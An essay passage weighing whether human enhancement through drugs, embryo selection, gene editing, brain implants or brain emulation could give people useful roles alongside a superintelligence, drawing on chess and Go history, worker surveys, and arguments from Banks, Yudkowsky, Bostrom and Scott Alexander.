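Players of chess and Go have lived with superior machines for longer than anyone else. The computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, in 1997. In December 2022, the website Chess.com announced that it had reached 100 million members. That figure counts accounts rather than active players, and the pandemic and a television drama about a chess prodigy contributed a lot to the growth. Still, it shows that people did not lose interest in chess once machines had mastered it.

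Human play also improved. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program far stronger than any person to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions changed little for decades, then rose after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had tried in the same position before. They improved by learning from a superior machine, which is a mild form of what supporters of augmentation hope for, but they still could not compete with it.

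Players describe the change differently. Lee said he retired in 2019 because, even if he became the best human player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean Go association, so the machine may not have been his only reason. Ke Jie, who was ranked first in the world when AlphaGo beat him in 2017, compared the program to a god of Go and later won more titles. Two famous players are too few to show how common either reaction is, and interviews miss people who gave up quietly or never started.

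The games are also weaker evidence about usefulness than they first appear. Nobody ever needed a chess move, so when machines took away players' chance to be the best, the players lost status. Coaches and commentators came closer to losing a useful role, because a free program now judges any position better than a grandmaster can. They still find work because a program that gives the best move does not necessarily explain it in a way a child can follow. A superintelligence could explain it too, and the child would then need some other reason to want a human teacher.

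### Which tasks workers find meaningful

Long before machines can do everything, they will take over some tasks, so people may keep their jobs but lose the parts they value. Two 2026 studies examined this, apparently using the same survey, in which 202 American workers rated 171 tasks from their own occupations.

Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, used five statements to measure how pointless workers found their tasks. One of them, "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change", almost matches the definition of a useful role used here. The others concern bureaucracy, the organisation's goals, embarrassment and a general feeling of pointlessness. Across 620 ratings, an increase of one standard deviation in pointlessness was associated with a 0.39-point increase, on a five-point scale, in how much the worker wanted AI to take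 over the task. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, and recording vital signs less so.

This gives some support to the second premise, because it shows that people want to keep the tasks that seem to matter. But pointless tasks also tend to be repetitive, so workers may want to hand them over because they are boring. Interpreting a test is both more useful and more interesting than writing down a temperature, and we cannot tell from the survey whether the nurse would miss the usefulness or the interest.

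Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked whether AI is likely to take the tasks that people like. They used the language model GPT-4o to extend the workers' ratings to 10,131 tasks, and an index based on patents to estimate which tasks AI could perform or greatly speed up. They then compared 3,179 tasks exposed to AI with 2,349 less exposed ones, all done mainly on a computer. On a five-point scale, the exposed tasks scored higher for creativity (by 0.29), making workers happy (0.13) and freedom in how to do them (0.11). They scored lower for personal contact (by 0.23), awareness of emotions (0.21), building relationships (0.15) and social support (0.11).

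Ranjit and colleagues warn of "mass demoralization", in which people keep their jobs but lose the sense that the work is theirs. The evidence for this is thin. The differences are small, and whether a task felt "meaningful and worthwhile" was not among the seven qualities that clearly differed. Most of the ratings came from a model imitating workers. When Ranjit and colleagues used only the human ratings, six of the seven differences were in the same direction, but the largest, in creativity, was not.

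Exposure to present-day AI is a poor guide to the effects of a superintelligence, which could also do the less exposed tasks. These include counselling students, mentoring new colleagues and presenting offers to home sellers. A seller probably wants only the best price and would be happy to hear it from a machine, but a new teacher might prefer a mentor who had once forgotten what to say in front of a class.

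## The ways to augment people and how far each has got

No technology available in 2026 makes a healthy adult much better at thinking. The third premise of the case for augmentation is that a superintelligence could greatly raise human abilities, so it matters why existing methods achieve so little. Some obstacles are gaps in knowledge, such as which genetic differences affect intelligence, and a superintelligence could probably fill those quickly, but it could do much less to shorten the time a child takes to grow up.

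### Drugs

Many people already take drugs to think better. Caffeine keeps them alert, and some students use methylphenidate, a treatment for attention deficit disorder, or modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined experiments on healthy adults and found that methylphenidate improved mental performance by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12. On an IQ test, gains of that size would be about three and two points. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave such drugs to 40 adults and asked them to find the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack. The drugs made people try harder, but the quality of their effort fell.

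A superintelligence could design better drugs, and living adults could use them as soon as trials showed they were safe. But a drug can only adjust the brain a person already has. Evolution has been adjusting the same chemistry for a long time, so it would be surprising if a simple change made everyone much cleverer without drawbacks. Changes that use more energy are more promising, because our ancestors were often short of food and most people now are not.

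### Choosing embryos

In vitro fertilisation often produces several embryos, and parents can choose among them by their genes. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and adds up the small effects of many genetic differences. The total, called a polygenic score, predicts one of the child's traits. Patients in some countries can already buy such scores for disease risk, according to the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (2024). The American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight also sell predictions of intelligence. *Foretelling the Future* (2025) still describes the method as experimental, because most of the evidence comes from models rather than children.

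The expected gain is how far the embryo with the highest score should exceed the average one:

gain = E(n) × s, where s = 15 × √(R² / 2).

E(n) is the average highest value among n random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and s is the spread of predicted scores among siblings, in IQ points. R² is the share of IQ variation in the population that the predictor explains, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The formula halves R² because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs between siblings.

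Published predictors of IQ explain roughly a tenth of the variance. With R² at 0.10, s is 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. The best of ten draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos should gain about 5 points. The table gives the gain for other numbers of embryos and for better predictors.

| Embryos | E(n) | Gain if the predictor explains 10% | 33% | 50% |
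|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.9 | 19.8 | 24.3 |

Choosing from more embryos soon adds very little. Doubling the gain from choosing among ten embryos would take nearly 600, but a predictor that explained four times as much of the variance would double the gain with the same ten.

The best-known estimate, from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), is a gain of 11.5 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. It uses a spread of 7.5 points among siblings, which requires a predictor that explains half the variance. Even with that predictor, Shulman and Bostrom expected the impact over 50 years to be "significant (but likely not drastic)". *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017,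 estimated that common genetic differences could explain a third or more of the variance, which limits the gain to about 9 points. In 2019 Karavani, Zuk and colleagues calculated that the predictors then available would yield about 2.5 points. A more recent simulation of 100,000 families, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, gave a gain of 6 points. By the formula, that gain requires a predictor that explains 13 or 14 percent of the variance. The essay adds that one person's results on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

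The real gain is probably smaller than the formula suggests. Part of what a score predicts in the general population comes from the homes people grew up in, and siblings share a home. If half of the apparent effect came from the home, the 5-point gain would fall to about 2.5. Scores also work less well in some populations than in others, as *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (2024) notes. The gain is also only an average. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a child from the top-scoring of ten embryos has a little under a two-in-three chance of testing higher than a sibling from an embryo picked at random.

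Much larger gains would require many generations of selection. Shulman and Bostrom considered doing this in a laboratory, by growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, combining them and selecting again. They estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by up to 65 points. About one person in 135,000 today scores that far above average. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has yet done this with people. Children born after repeated selection would also have combinations of genes far outside the range in which anyone has tested the predictor.

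A superintelligence could find out which genetic differences matter and perhaps make laboratory-grown eggs safe. But even a child conceived immediately afterwards would need about two decades to grow up, and nobody could be sure until then that the selection had worked. For adults who have already lost their useful roles, selection offers only the hope that their children will be more capable.

### Editing genes

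Embryo selection can only choose among the genes that two parents have, while editing could introduce any variant and would need only one embryo. The usual tool, CRISPR, uses a guide molecule to find a chosen stretch of DNA and an enzyme to cut it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, targeting one gene to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

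Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic differences, most with tiny effects. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 20 points would take 100 edits. If each edit also carried a 1 percent risk of serious damage, only 37 percent of embryos would escape harm. The scores that clinics use do not identify which edits to make, because many of the differences they count have no effect themselves and are only near others that do. This doesn't matter when choosing between embryos, because neighbouring DNA is usually inherited together, but editing the wrong piece would achieve nothing.

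Editing genes to raise intelligence would be harder in adults than in embryos. In 2025 American doctors treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease by editing cells in his liver, which easily takes up gene-editing particles from the blood. A treatment for intelligence would have to reach billions of neurons in the brain. Many of the relevant genes may also act mainly while the brain is forming, in which case changing them in an adult would have little effect.

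Most of these problems are gaps in knowledge, so a superintelligence might help more here than with embryo selection. It could identify which genetic differences actually cause the effect, make editing more accurate and design particles that reach the brain. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an essay from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that several biotechnology researchers see promising near-term approaches, and that AI built for biotechnology might speed the work. The essay expresses hope for people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein, mainly so they could work on AI alignment, but describes success as very uncertain.

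People with edited genes might have much better ideas than anyone alive today, but no edit would make their brains as fast as a machine. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at no more than about 100 metres a second. Electronic circuits switch billions of times a second and send signals at close to the speed of light.

### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons and turns it into commands for a machine. Neuralink, a company co-founded by Elon Musk, uses a surgical robot to place electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. Software learns which patterns of activity go with which movements, so a paralysed person can move a cursor on a screen by trying to move a hand. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's own publications, reports 21 participants by January 2026 and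 trials in four countries. No health authority has approved the implant for general use.

In October 2026 Neuralink announced that one participant had controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits a second, beating the company's earlier record of 10.39. On a grid of 1,024 squares, each correct choice conveys 10 bits, so this rate would mean about 68 correct choices a minute. Neuralink says people without a disability average 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) cautions that the company itself reported the record, and that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods.

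Neuralink announced at the same time that it had cut recalibration time for some participants, which may matter more to patients. Participants had been spending about 55 minutes a week recalibrating the software because the signals that electrodes pick up drift from day to day. Neuralink then trained the software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from all its participants, and some of them now need only ten minutes a week.

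Implants can also turn attempted speech into words. In late October 2026 Neuralink reported that a participant with the paralysing disease ALS had reached 75 words a minute in his first week of use, with 5.8 percent of the words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000 words, according to the Russian news report *«Телепатия»* (2026). In the most thorough academic study, researchers at the University of California, Davis, followed Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, through more than 3,800 hours of use at home. He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with about 6 when he typed by moving his head, and the system was 99.2 percent accurate when he copied set sentences. People usually converse at about 160 words a minute, according to The Compute Optimist's *AI Is Helping People With Paralysis Reclaim Their Voices*, which describes the study. In 2023 a Stanford team had already reached 62 words a minute with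 another patient but got almost a quarter of the words wrong, so accuracy has since improved much more than speed.

These devices restore abilities that patients have lost but have not yet given healthy people new ones. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision impairment. Musk expects much more, and in an interview for Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024) he spoke of 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 he promised that in a few years output would far exceed the fastest speech or typing.

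Other companies are pursuing faster or less invasive links. Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits a second for its implant, but this device benchmark does not show that a patient could communicate at that rate. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to reach neurons with ultrasound and engineered molecules instead of electrodes in brain tissue. The newsletter *Neurotech Notables #56* (2026) gives reported valuations of $850 million for Merge and $9 billion for Neuralink, which reflect investors' hopes and are weak evidence of how well either technology works.

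### Why a faster link may not make thought faster

In his forecasts, Musk assumes that people think faster than they can speak or type. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister questioned this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), a survey of how much information people convey in tasks from typing to memory contests. They found that it is usually about 10 bits a second. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains that the choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but how hard the key is pressed does not. English text carries about one bit per character, because readers can guess most of what comes next. A typist who manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, therefore conveys about 10 bits a second. By the same calculation, Neuralink's 75 words a minute is about 6 bits a second and ordinary conversation about 13.

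This could mean that people take time to decide what to say or do next, and that a faster connection to a computer would not help them decide. A mathematician may spend a month on a proof that she can type in an afternoon. An implant with unlimited bandwidth would save her most of the typing time, but she would not work out the proof any faster.

Jiang separates three quantities that enthusiasts often conflate: the raw signal that the electrodes record, the brain states that software can distinguish in it, and what the person chooses to express. Adding electrodes increases the raw signal and helps software distinguish brain states, but what the person chooses to express may grow much more slowly. A speech implant can pick up words that a person is reading silently, holding back or considering. If the computer sent all of them, it would transmit more words, but many would not be words the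 person meant to say. Someone still has to choose among them, which takes time.

He also uses the example of turning a Rubik's cube. A skilled solver makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn, and the hands, spinal cord and sense of touch handle the rest. On this view the 10 bits measure only the decisions, while most of the complexity lies in carrying them out. Jiang also argues from evolution. Mammals' brains vary several thousandfold in size, but many of their rhythms run at similar frequencies, perhaps because they all control muscles that contract at similar speeds. If so, the body's timing is part of how the brain works, and disconnecting the body would not let the brain run faster.

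Jiang acknowledges that all the measurements come from people doing ordinary tasks with their bodies, so they cannot rule out faster thinking that is never expressed. Implants partly test this because they bypass the muscles, and so far people using them have reached about the same rate as people using a mouse. That fits the view that choosing is the slow part, but current devices sample a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons, in a region that controls movement. A device that recorded from regions involved in planning might do better, but Musk's forecast of a million bits a second is about 100,000 times the rate that Zheng and Meister found.

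Sending information into the brain through stimulation can improve feedback and might speed up learning, but Jiang doubts that anyone could upload a skill in one step. A pianist's skill depends on the size of her hands, the strength of her fingers and years of correcting mistakes by ear. Copying her brain activity into someone with different hands would not make that person a pianist. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or concepts directly. The brain editor in Bostrom's deep redundancy would have to do this to install a language overnight. A superintelligence might adapt a skill or a fact to the brain receiving it, but it would first need to know that brain's wiring in detail, and no existing method can map this in a living person.

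A brain-computer interface could also leave the biological brain unchanged and do the extra thinking in the computer. Neuralink's engineers have built a prototype that lets a patient silently call up Grok, an AI system made by another of Musk's companies, and tell it what to do on a computer. This is a great help to someone who cannot move, but it is a better tool rather than augmentation as defined here. A healthy person who silently asked a superintelligence a question and received the answer would be in a similar position to someone who asked it aloud.

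### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole-brain emulation would avoid the slowness of neurons by replacing them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the causes of a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which reproduces only the behaviour. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the model would probably invent a memory, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

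The work has three stages. The first is scanning, in which technicians preserve a brain chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The second is reconstruction, in which software traces every neuron through the images and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The third stage is building a working model from the map, which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls functionalization.

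The largest brain that anyone has completely mapped is a fruit fly's. It has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion, or about 600,000 times as many. According to the website for the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the largest dense map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. The largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole brain.

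Brain mapping is quickly getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first map of a worm's nervous system cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on young zebrafish has cut this to about $100. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion, though human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's.

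A superintelligence could remove much of this cost, because most of it is for checking. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites the Wellcome Trust's estimate that a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to photograph and $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Software that made no errors would eliminate the larger sum, but the photography would still take 20 electron microscopes about five years. A human brain has roughly 2,000 to 3,500 times the volume, so photographing it in the same time would require 40,000 to 70,000 microscopes. They could work on different slices at once, and a civilisation with automated factories could probably build enough of them.

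A perfect wiring map of a brain would not be enough to reproduce how it works. Scientists have had a map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, since 1986, but the best models of the worm still reproduce only some basic behaviours. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*. The map does not show how strongly one neuron will affect another, because connections that look alike can behave differently depending on which molecules they contain and how these are arranged. A neuron's response also depends on its shape and on chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue.

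Kording and colleagues propose training software to predict how each connection behaves from detailed images of its molecules, much as AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins. The software would need many examples of tissue that researchers had stimulated and recorded while it was alive and then imaged. The group reports that no collection of such data exists on the necessary scale. It suggests starting with the retina, where scientists can control the light going in and record the signals coming out, and says that if the programme cannot succeed there, it fails.

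Recording a whole living brain would be another way to find out how its neurons behave, but nobody has done this at the level of single neurons in any animal. Researchers have come closest with young zebrafish, recording about 80 percent of the brain, but usually too slowly to catch each time a neuron fires. In larger brains, tissue scatters the light used for recording, and brighter light heats and damages the cells. These are physical limits, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of brain structure to stay far ahead of recordings of activity. A superintelligence would therefore need to work out how neurons behave from the brain's structure. It could design and interpret the experiments better than people can, but it would still have to wait for living cells to respond.

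Existing computers are closer to what emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain would take one to three petabytes of memory and about 10^19 operations a second, with memory and the connections between chips as the main constraints. In November 2025 researchers using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku simulated a mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, as Dueweke (2025) reports for the Allen Institute. But they built it from data on many animals, so it represents mouse cortex in general and doesn't contain any particular mouse's memories. The details that such a model averages away would matter most to a person who wanted to continue as an emulation.

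If the remaining problems could be solved, emulation would bring a different kind of gain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* treats uploaded people as a risk because they could think very fast and modify themselves. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would get through a year's thought in under nine hours. It would need about a thousand times the computing power of one running at human speed. Its parts would also have to sit close together, because a millisecond's delay in the brain would have to shrink to a microsecond, in which light travels 300 metres. An emulation could also copy itself, or add new circuits without having to fit them inside a skull.

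All current methods of mapping a brain in enough detail to emulate it destroy the brain. A superintelligence might offer emulation to a living adult, but accepting would mean giving up the original brain and relying on the copy to be the same person. By contrast, a surgeon can usually remove an implant that someone dislikes, and a drug wears off by itself.

| Route | Size of gain | Delay | Who could use it | Machine speed? |
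|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | About 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in healthy adults | Hours for existing drugs; new ones need trials | Living adults | No |
| Embryo selection | About 5 IQ points from ten embryos; up to 65 in theory after five rounds in a laboratory | About 20 years for the child to grow up | Only future children | No |
| Gene editing | Nobody has shown a gain in intelligence; large gains are possible in theory | About 20 years for embryos; unknown for adults | Future children; adults if a treatment can reach the brain and still has an effect there | No |
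| Brain-computer interfaces | Cursor control slightly better than with a mouse; no measured gain in thinking | Now for patients in trials; unknown for healthy people | Living adults | Only if the computer does the thinking |
| Whole-brain emulation | Unknown, but could be very large | Unknown; the largest complete map is a fly's brain | Adults willing to have their brains destroyed in scanning | Yes |

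## Whether augmentation would give people useful roles again

The fourth premise of the case for augmentation is that augmented people would have useful things to do, and the fifth is that they would still be themselves. Neither would be guaranteed even if a superintelligence could make anyone as capable as they wish. For example, a surgeon twice as skilled as any alive today would have nothing useful to do in a world without illness.

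### The Culture's people and its Minds

The best-known argument about roles for people alongside superintelligences is a criticism of science fiction. Iain M. Banks's novels describe the Culture, a civilisation in which superintelligent machines called Minds run the large ships and population centres. Its human citizens are healthy, good-looking and so well supplied that they don't need money. Banks writes that the only desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was "the urge not to feel useless". The Culture's agents therefore study less advanced civilisations and sometimes interfere in their history. These good works are the Culture's sole justification for the pleasant life at home.

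In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that this arrangement fails because people need to be needed, and the Minds could do the good works better and faster without them. He compares the people to the four children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia who help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch. Aslan had mustered an army before the children appeared and could have led it himself, so he didn't need them. Yudkowsky thinks a role has the same defect whenever someone hands it out to give a person's life meaning and a Mind could fill it instantly.

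He also doubts that good works could justify a civilisation even if people were needed for them. Rescuing people is a task to finish as fast as possible, and a civilisation that does it well will run out of people to rescue. He concludes that if life in the Culture is not worth living for its own sake, that life should change. Anyone who wants augmentation so they can relieve suffering faces the same difficulty, because the better they become at it, the sooner they will no longer be needed.

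Yudkowsky's objection would still apply if laws forbade Banks's Minds from manipulating people. He asks readers whether they would prefer a world with the same health, wealth, freedom and prospects but no Minds. To those who answer that nobody could have the Culture's wealth without the Minds, he replies that they are already treating the Minds as a drawback to be accepted in exchange for that wealth.

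This is an appeal to a preference, and several readers did not share it. One wanted superintelligences nearby for the sake of diversity, and added that he was never going to be the main character anyway. Another complained that Yudkowsky was stating his intuitions rather than arguing for them. Yudkowsky answered that people who disagree about what is worth wanting for its own sake can do little except share the images that make one outcome appealing. That is fair, but it means the essay can't establish how many people would object to living beside Minds.

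### Yudkowsky's remedies

Yudkowsky thinks it obvious that the Culture's citizens ought to grow into Minds themselves. Instead they seem no cleverer after four hundred years than they were as young adults, and then they choose to die. He wants people to grow in intelligence at a "eudaimonic" rate, one that is good for them, and eventually to decide what sort of galaxy to create, doing much of this themselves. When someone in the Culture asks a Mind how to get something, the Mind provides it, but Yudkowsky would sometimes have the Mind tell them to work it out.

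Growing takes time, and until people catch up, superintelligences remain better at everything. He therefore adds that either superintelligences could stay off people's "playing field" or human-level minds could have different emotions, so that they would not feel overshadowed. He suggests the second for people who do not exist yet. People already alive might prefer to remain the main characters for now, and he wants the future to begin with concern for them.

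He would also make the first superintelligence non-conscious, if possible. Creating a new kind of conscious mind is irreversible, and it might commit humanity to handing over to a successor before anyone had agreed to that.

Changing people's emotions would not make them more useful. People changed in this way would be as redundant as everyone else but would not mind, so the second premise, that people need to be of use, would not hold for them. Of the remedies, only growth and restraint could supply useful roles.

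### What Bostrom's posthumans would gain

Bostrom (2008) made an earlier and more cheerful case for growth in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any human can now reach without new technology. The three capacities he considers are staying healthy and active, thinking (which includes appreciating music and humour), and enjoying life and responding well to it. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people could benefit from becoming posthuman.

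Much of Bostrom's argument relies on people who already have long lives or great ability, since they are best placed to judge whether more is worth having. Most healthy ninety-year-olds want another year. Gifted musicians seem at least as eager as other people to become more musical, so ability, unlike money, does not appear to lose its appeal as people gain more of it. It would be surprising if that appeal stopped exactly at the top of the present human range. Bostrom admits that his evidence about talented people is anecdotal, and that some of them may be talented because they were unusually keen to begin with.

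He also describes how such a life might go. At first the person gives up evenings of television to play in a jazz band and helps set up a group that campaigns for political prisoners. By the age of 170 she speaks a language that can express thoughts no human could have, plays games that challenge all her abilities, and works to reduce the suffering of wild animals.

The music and the games could survive alongside an aligned superintelligence, but the good works probably could not, because the superintelligence would already have freed the prisoners and helped the animals if people wanted that. Bostrom asks how good a life is for the person living it and explicitly sets social consequences aside. He also assumes that society would offer posthumans opportunities broadly like those people have today, and a superintelligence puts that assumption in doubt. His paper therefore gives people good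 reasons to want augmentation, but it does not support the premise that augmentation would make them useful.

### A person raised part of the way

Suppose the small-town doctor accepts augmentation after her clinic closes. She used to misdiagnose one patient in 20 and now misdiagnoses one in 1,000, which makes her better than any doctor in history. The machine misdiagnoses one in 100,000. If there is a machine for every patient, patients who see her instead do slightly worse, so her diagnoses are not useful in the sense defined earlier. If machines are scarce, she is useful by comparative advantage, but she already was before her augmentation.

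A patient who prefers a human doctor now runs an extra risk of misdiagnosis of about 0.1 percent, down from about 5 percent before the doctor was augmented. Similarly, if the father who wants to teach his daughter to read became almost as good a teacher as the robot nanny, he could teach her himself and do her hardly any harm. Partial augmentation is therefore most helpful in roles where somebody already wants a human, or one human in particular. It removes a good reason for giving up these roles, though it does not create them.

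Partly augmented people might also be useful for checking the superintelligence. People living under such a system can't rely only on its assurance that it is aligned. Someone who can follow more of its reasoning may catch problems that others would miss, even if she is worse than the machine at every other task. A second machine could do the checking, but then people would have to decide whether to trust that one. How useful human inspectors would be depends on how large the gap in intelligence remains, and the world may need only a few thousand of them.

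Some enthusiasts hope to close the gap with AI by merging with it. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander argues that this won't happen by default. He notes that surgeons could already implant guns or swords in people's arms, but that it would be a terrible idea. He argues that a real merger would go well beyond a brain-computer interface and rewire every part of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense the brain still belonged to the person.

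He also expects that an AI alone will before long outperform a merged human and AI, just as chess engines came to outperform human-machine teams. There might be a period of about ten years when the combination is best, but he thinks it will be over by the time anyone knows how to merge. A few rich eccentrics might merge later, but they would end up only "slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else".

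The argument about swords is weak. A soldier has no reason to have a sword implanted because he can simply pick one up, but many deaf people accept cochlear implants because nothing they could carry works as well. The comparison with chess is better, but the players in those teams still had ordinary brains. It applies to any merger in which the machine has to wait for a slow human part. If augmentation replaces the slow parts too, the human no longer holds the machine back. Alexander's other worry then becomes the serious one, because there may be little left of the person who wanted to merge.

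### A person raised all the way

Now suppose the doctor matches the machine, perhaps by becoming a whole-brain emulation on fast hardware. She no longer makes more mistakes than the machine does, but she needs far more resources than before, and those resources could run another machine instead. The point of the earlier widget example therefore applies to augmented people too.

Suppose her ordinary life takes one unit of resources and thinking at the machine's level takes another 100. Machines could do 100 units of work with those 100 units. If she uses a fifth of her new capacity to be herself, with her memories, moods and worries about her daughter, she does 80. That is 80 more than if the resources had sat idle, but 20 fewer than another machine would have done with them.

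A rich society might gladly accept that loss to let its members be useful, as long as the missing 20 units were not somebody's medical care. But it would then be subsidising her role, which looks rather like the roles the Culture hands out. If she could work as efficiently as a machine, there would be no subsidy. Like the surgeon described earlier, who got her job ahead of an equally good candidate, she would be doing work that somebody had to do, which may be as much as anyone can reasonably expect from augmentation.

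Augmentation would give people useful roles only if there were still work that somebody had to do. One commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* thought the Minds in Banks's novels were hardly better off than the humans. He could dabble in obsolete skills as a human or be "a celestial truck driver" as a Mind, and he considered both a waste of time. Research roles would also be limited, because each discovery needs to be made only once. If eight billion people reached the machines' level and worked separately on 80 million open questions, at least 99% of them would never be the first to answer one. New questions would keep arising, but the machines would be working on those too.

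Augmenting people to match the machines would therefore make them useful only if the machines had left some work undone. That might happen if resources were scarce, and each extra mind would then help. If resources were plentiful, the machines would have to leave work for people deliberately.

### When the machine holds back

If a superintelligence leaves some work undone, people of any ability can have useful roles, with or without augmentation. For example, a town that wants a theatre might ask the superintelligence not to build it, even though it could do so overnight. The townspeople spend three years building it themselves, and it turns out well because the architect understands sound and the bricklayer is careful. Both have useful roles by the definition, since the theatre would have been worse without them, but they also know they are needed only because the superintelligence didn't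 build it.

People can be useful even when someone else could easily have helped. A worker who digs a well for a poor village is useful, although a billionaire could have paid for a hundred wells and didn't, because the villagers need water regardless of why nobody provided it sooner. Her work looks much worse if she asked the billionaire not to pay so that she could do the digging. In the theatre's case, the people who asked the machine to hold back are the same ones who have to wait three years for a play.

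Restraint is therefore easiest to justify when the people it leaves worse off have chosen it. It is very hard to justify when it leaves people ill, hungry or in danger. A superintelligence that left a patient ill so that a doctor could treat him would be allowing harm it could prevent, even if it didn't cause the harm, as the firefighter's colleague did in the earlier example. The superintelligence could instead carry out the rescues and leave people to decide, more slowly, what to build and how to live. This division fits Yudkowsky's view that rescues should happen as fast as possible.

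That division gives a role to the architect but not to the doctor. She wants to help strangers who are in trouble, and it would be wrong for a superintelligence to hold back and leave them in trouble for her sake. Augmentation can't give her that role either, because the patients would already be well however capable she became.

Even for the theatre, people's consent may not last. After a wet winter with half a roof, many townspeople would like to call in the machine. If they can, the bricklayer is useful only until they do, though the same is true of any worker whose customers can go elsewhere. If they can't, the superintelligence is overruling them. One commenter on the essay observed that when a tap breaks, people call a plumber and don't think about self-reliance. Most people probably want to do a few things for themselves and have help with the rest, but they would choose different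 things, and the town has to make a single choice about the theatre for everyone.

A superintelligence also couldn't withdraw completely. Another commenter argued that the Culture's humans do need the Minds to protect them from people who want to seize power. Somebody would have to stop other groups from building a superintelligence that did not hold back. A superintelligence that only protected people would be a real improvement on one that did everything, but people would still depend on its goodwill.

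### Restraining the fastest people

Restraining machines would not be enough to keep people's efforts useful if people could grow as fast as they liked. A commenter asked Yudkowsky what would happen to everyone else when the first person became a Mind. Among six billion people, somebody's ideal rate of growth will be "really really fast". That person could make everyone else's efforts superfluous, just as the machine would have done. Even ordinary differences in growth rate would be enough. If one person's abilities grow by 1 percent a year and another's by 10 percent, after a century the first person's will have multiplied by 2.7 and the second's by nearly 14,000.

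Yudkowsky had thought of this and called it a coordination problem. If others around them can gain power without limit, everybody may have to grow faster than is good for them just to keep up. He suggested that a superintelligence could separate those who grow too fast from the rest, or slow down their experience of time. Suppose one woman's abilities double with every year she experiences, while most people's take ten years to double. If her mind runs at a tenth of the normal speed, her abilities will also double every ten calendar years. This could work for emulations, but a living brain slowed to a tenth of its speed would stop working properly.

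Others objected that people care how fast they run. In a century the slowed woman would live through only ten years. If nobody dies of old age, she might get the other ninety later, but meanwhile she would lose the company of everyone who ran at normal speed. People would tend to sort themselves into separate societies by pace, and those who started ahead would keep their lead.

The commenter who raised this last point preferred creating large numbers of new people with little desire for status, so that every existing person could be outstanding in some community. That might satisfy a wish for admiration, but it would not help a bricklayer who wants a theatre to stay dry. It would also mean bringing people into existence largely to serve as an audience.

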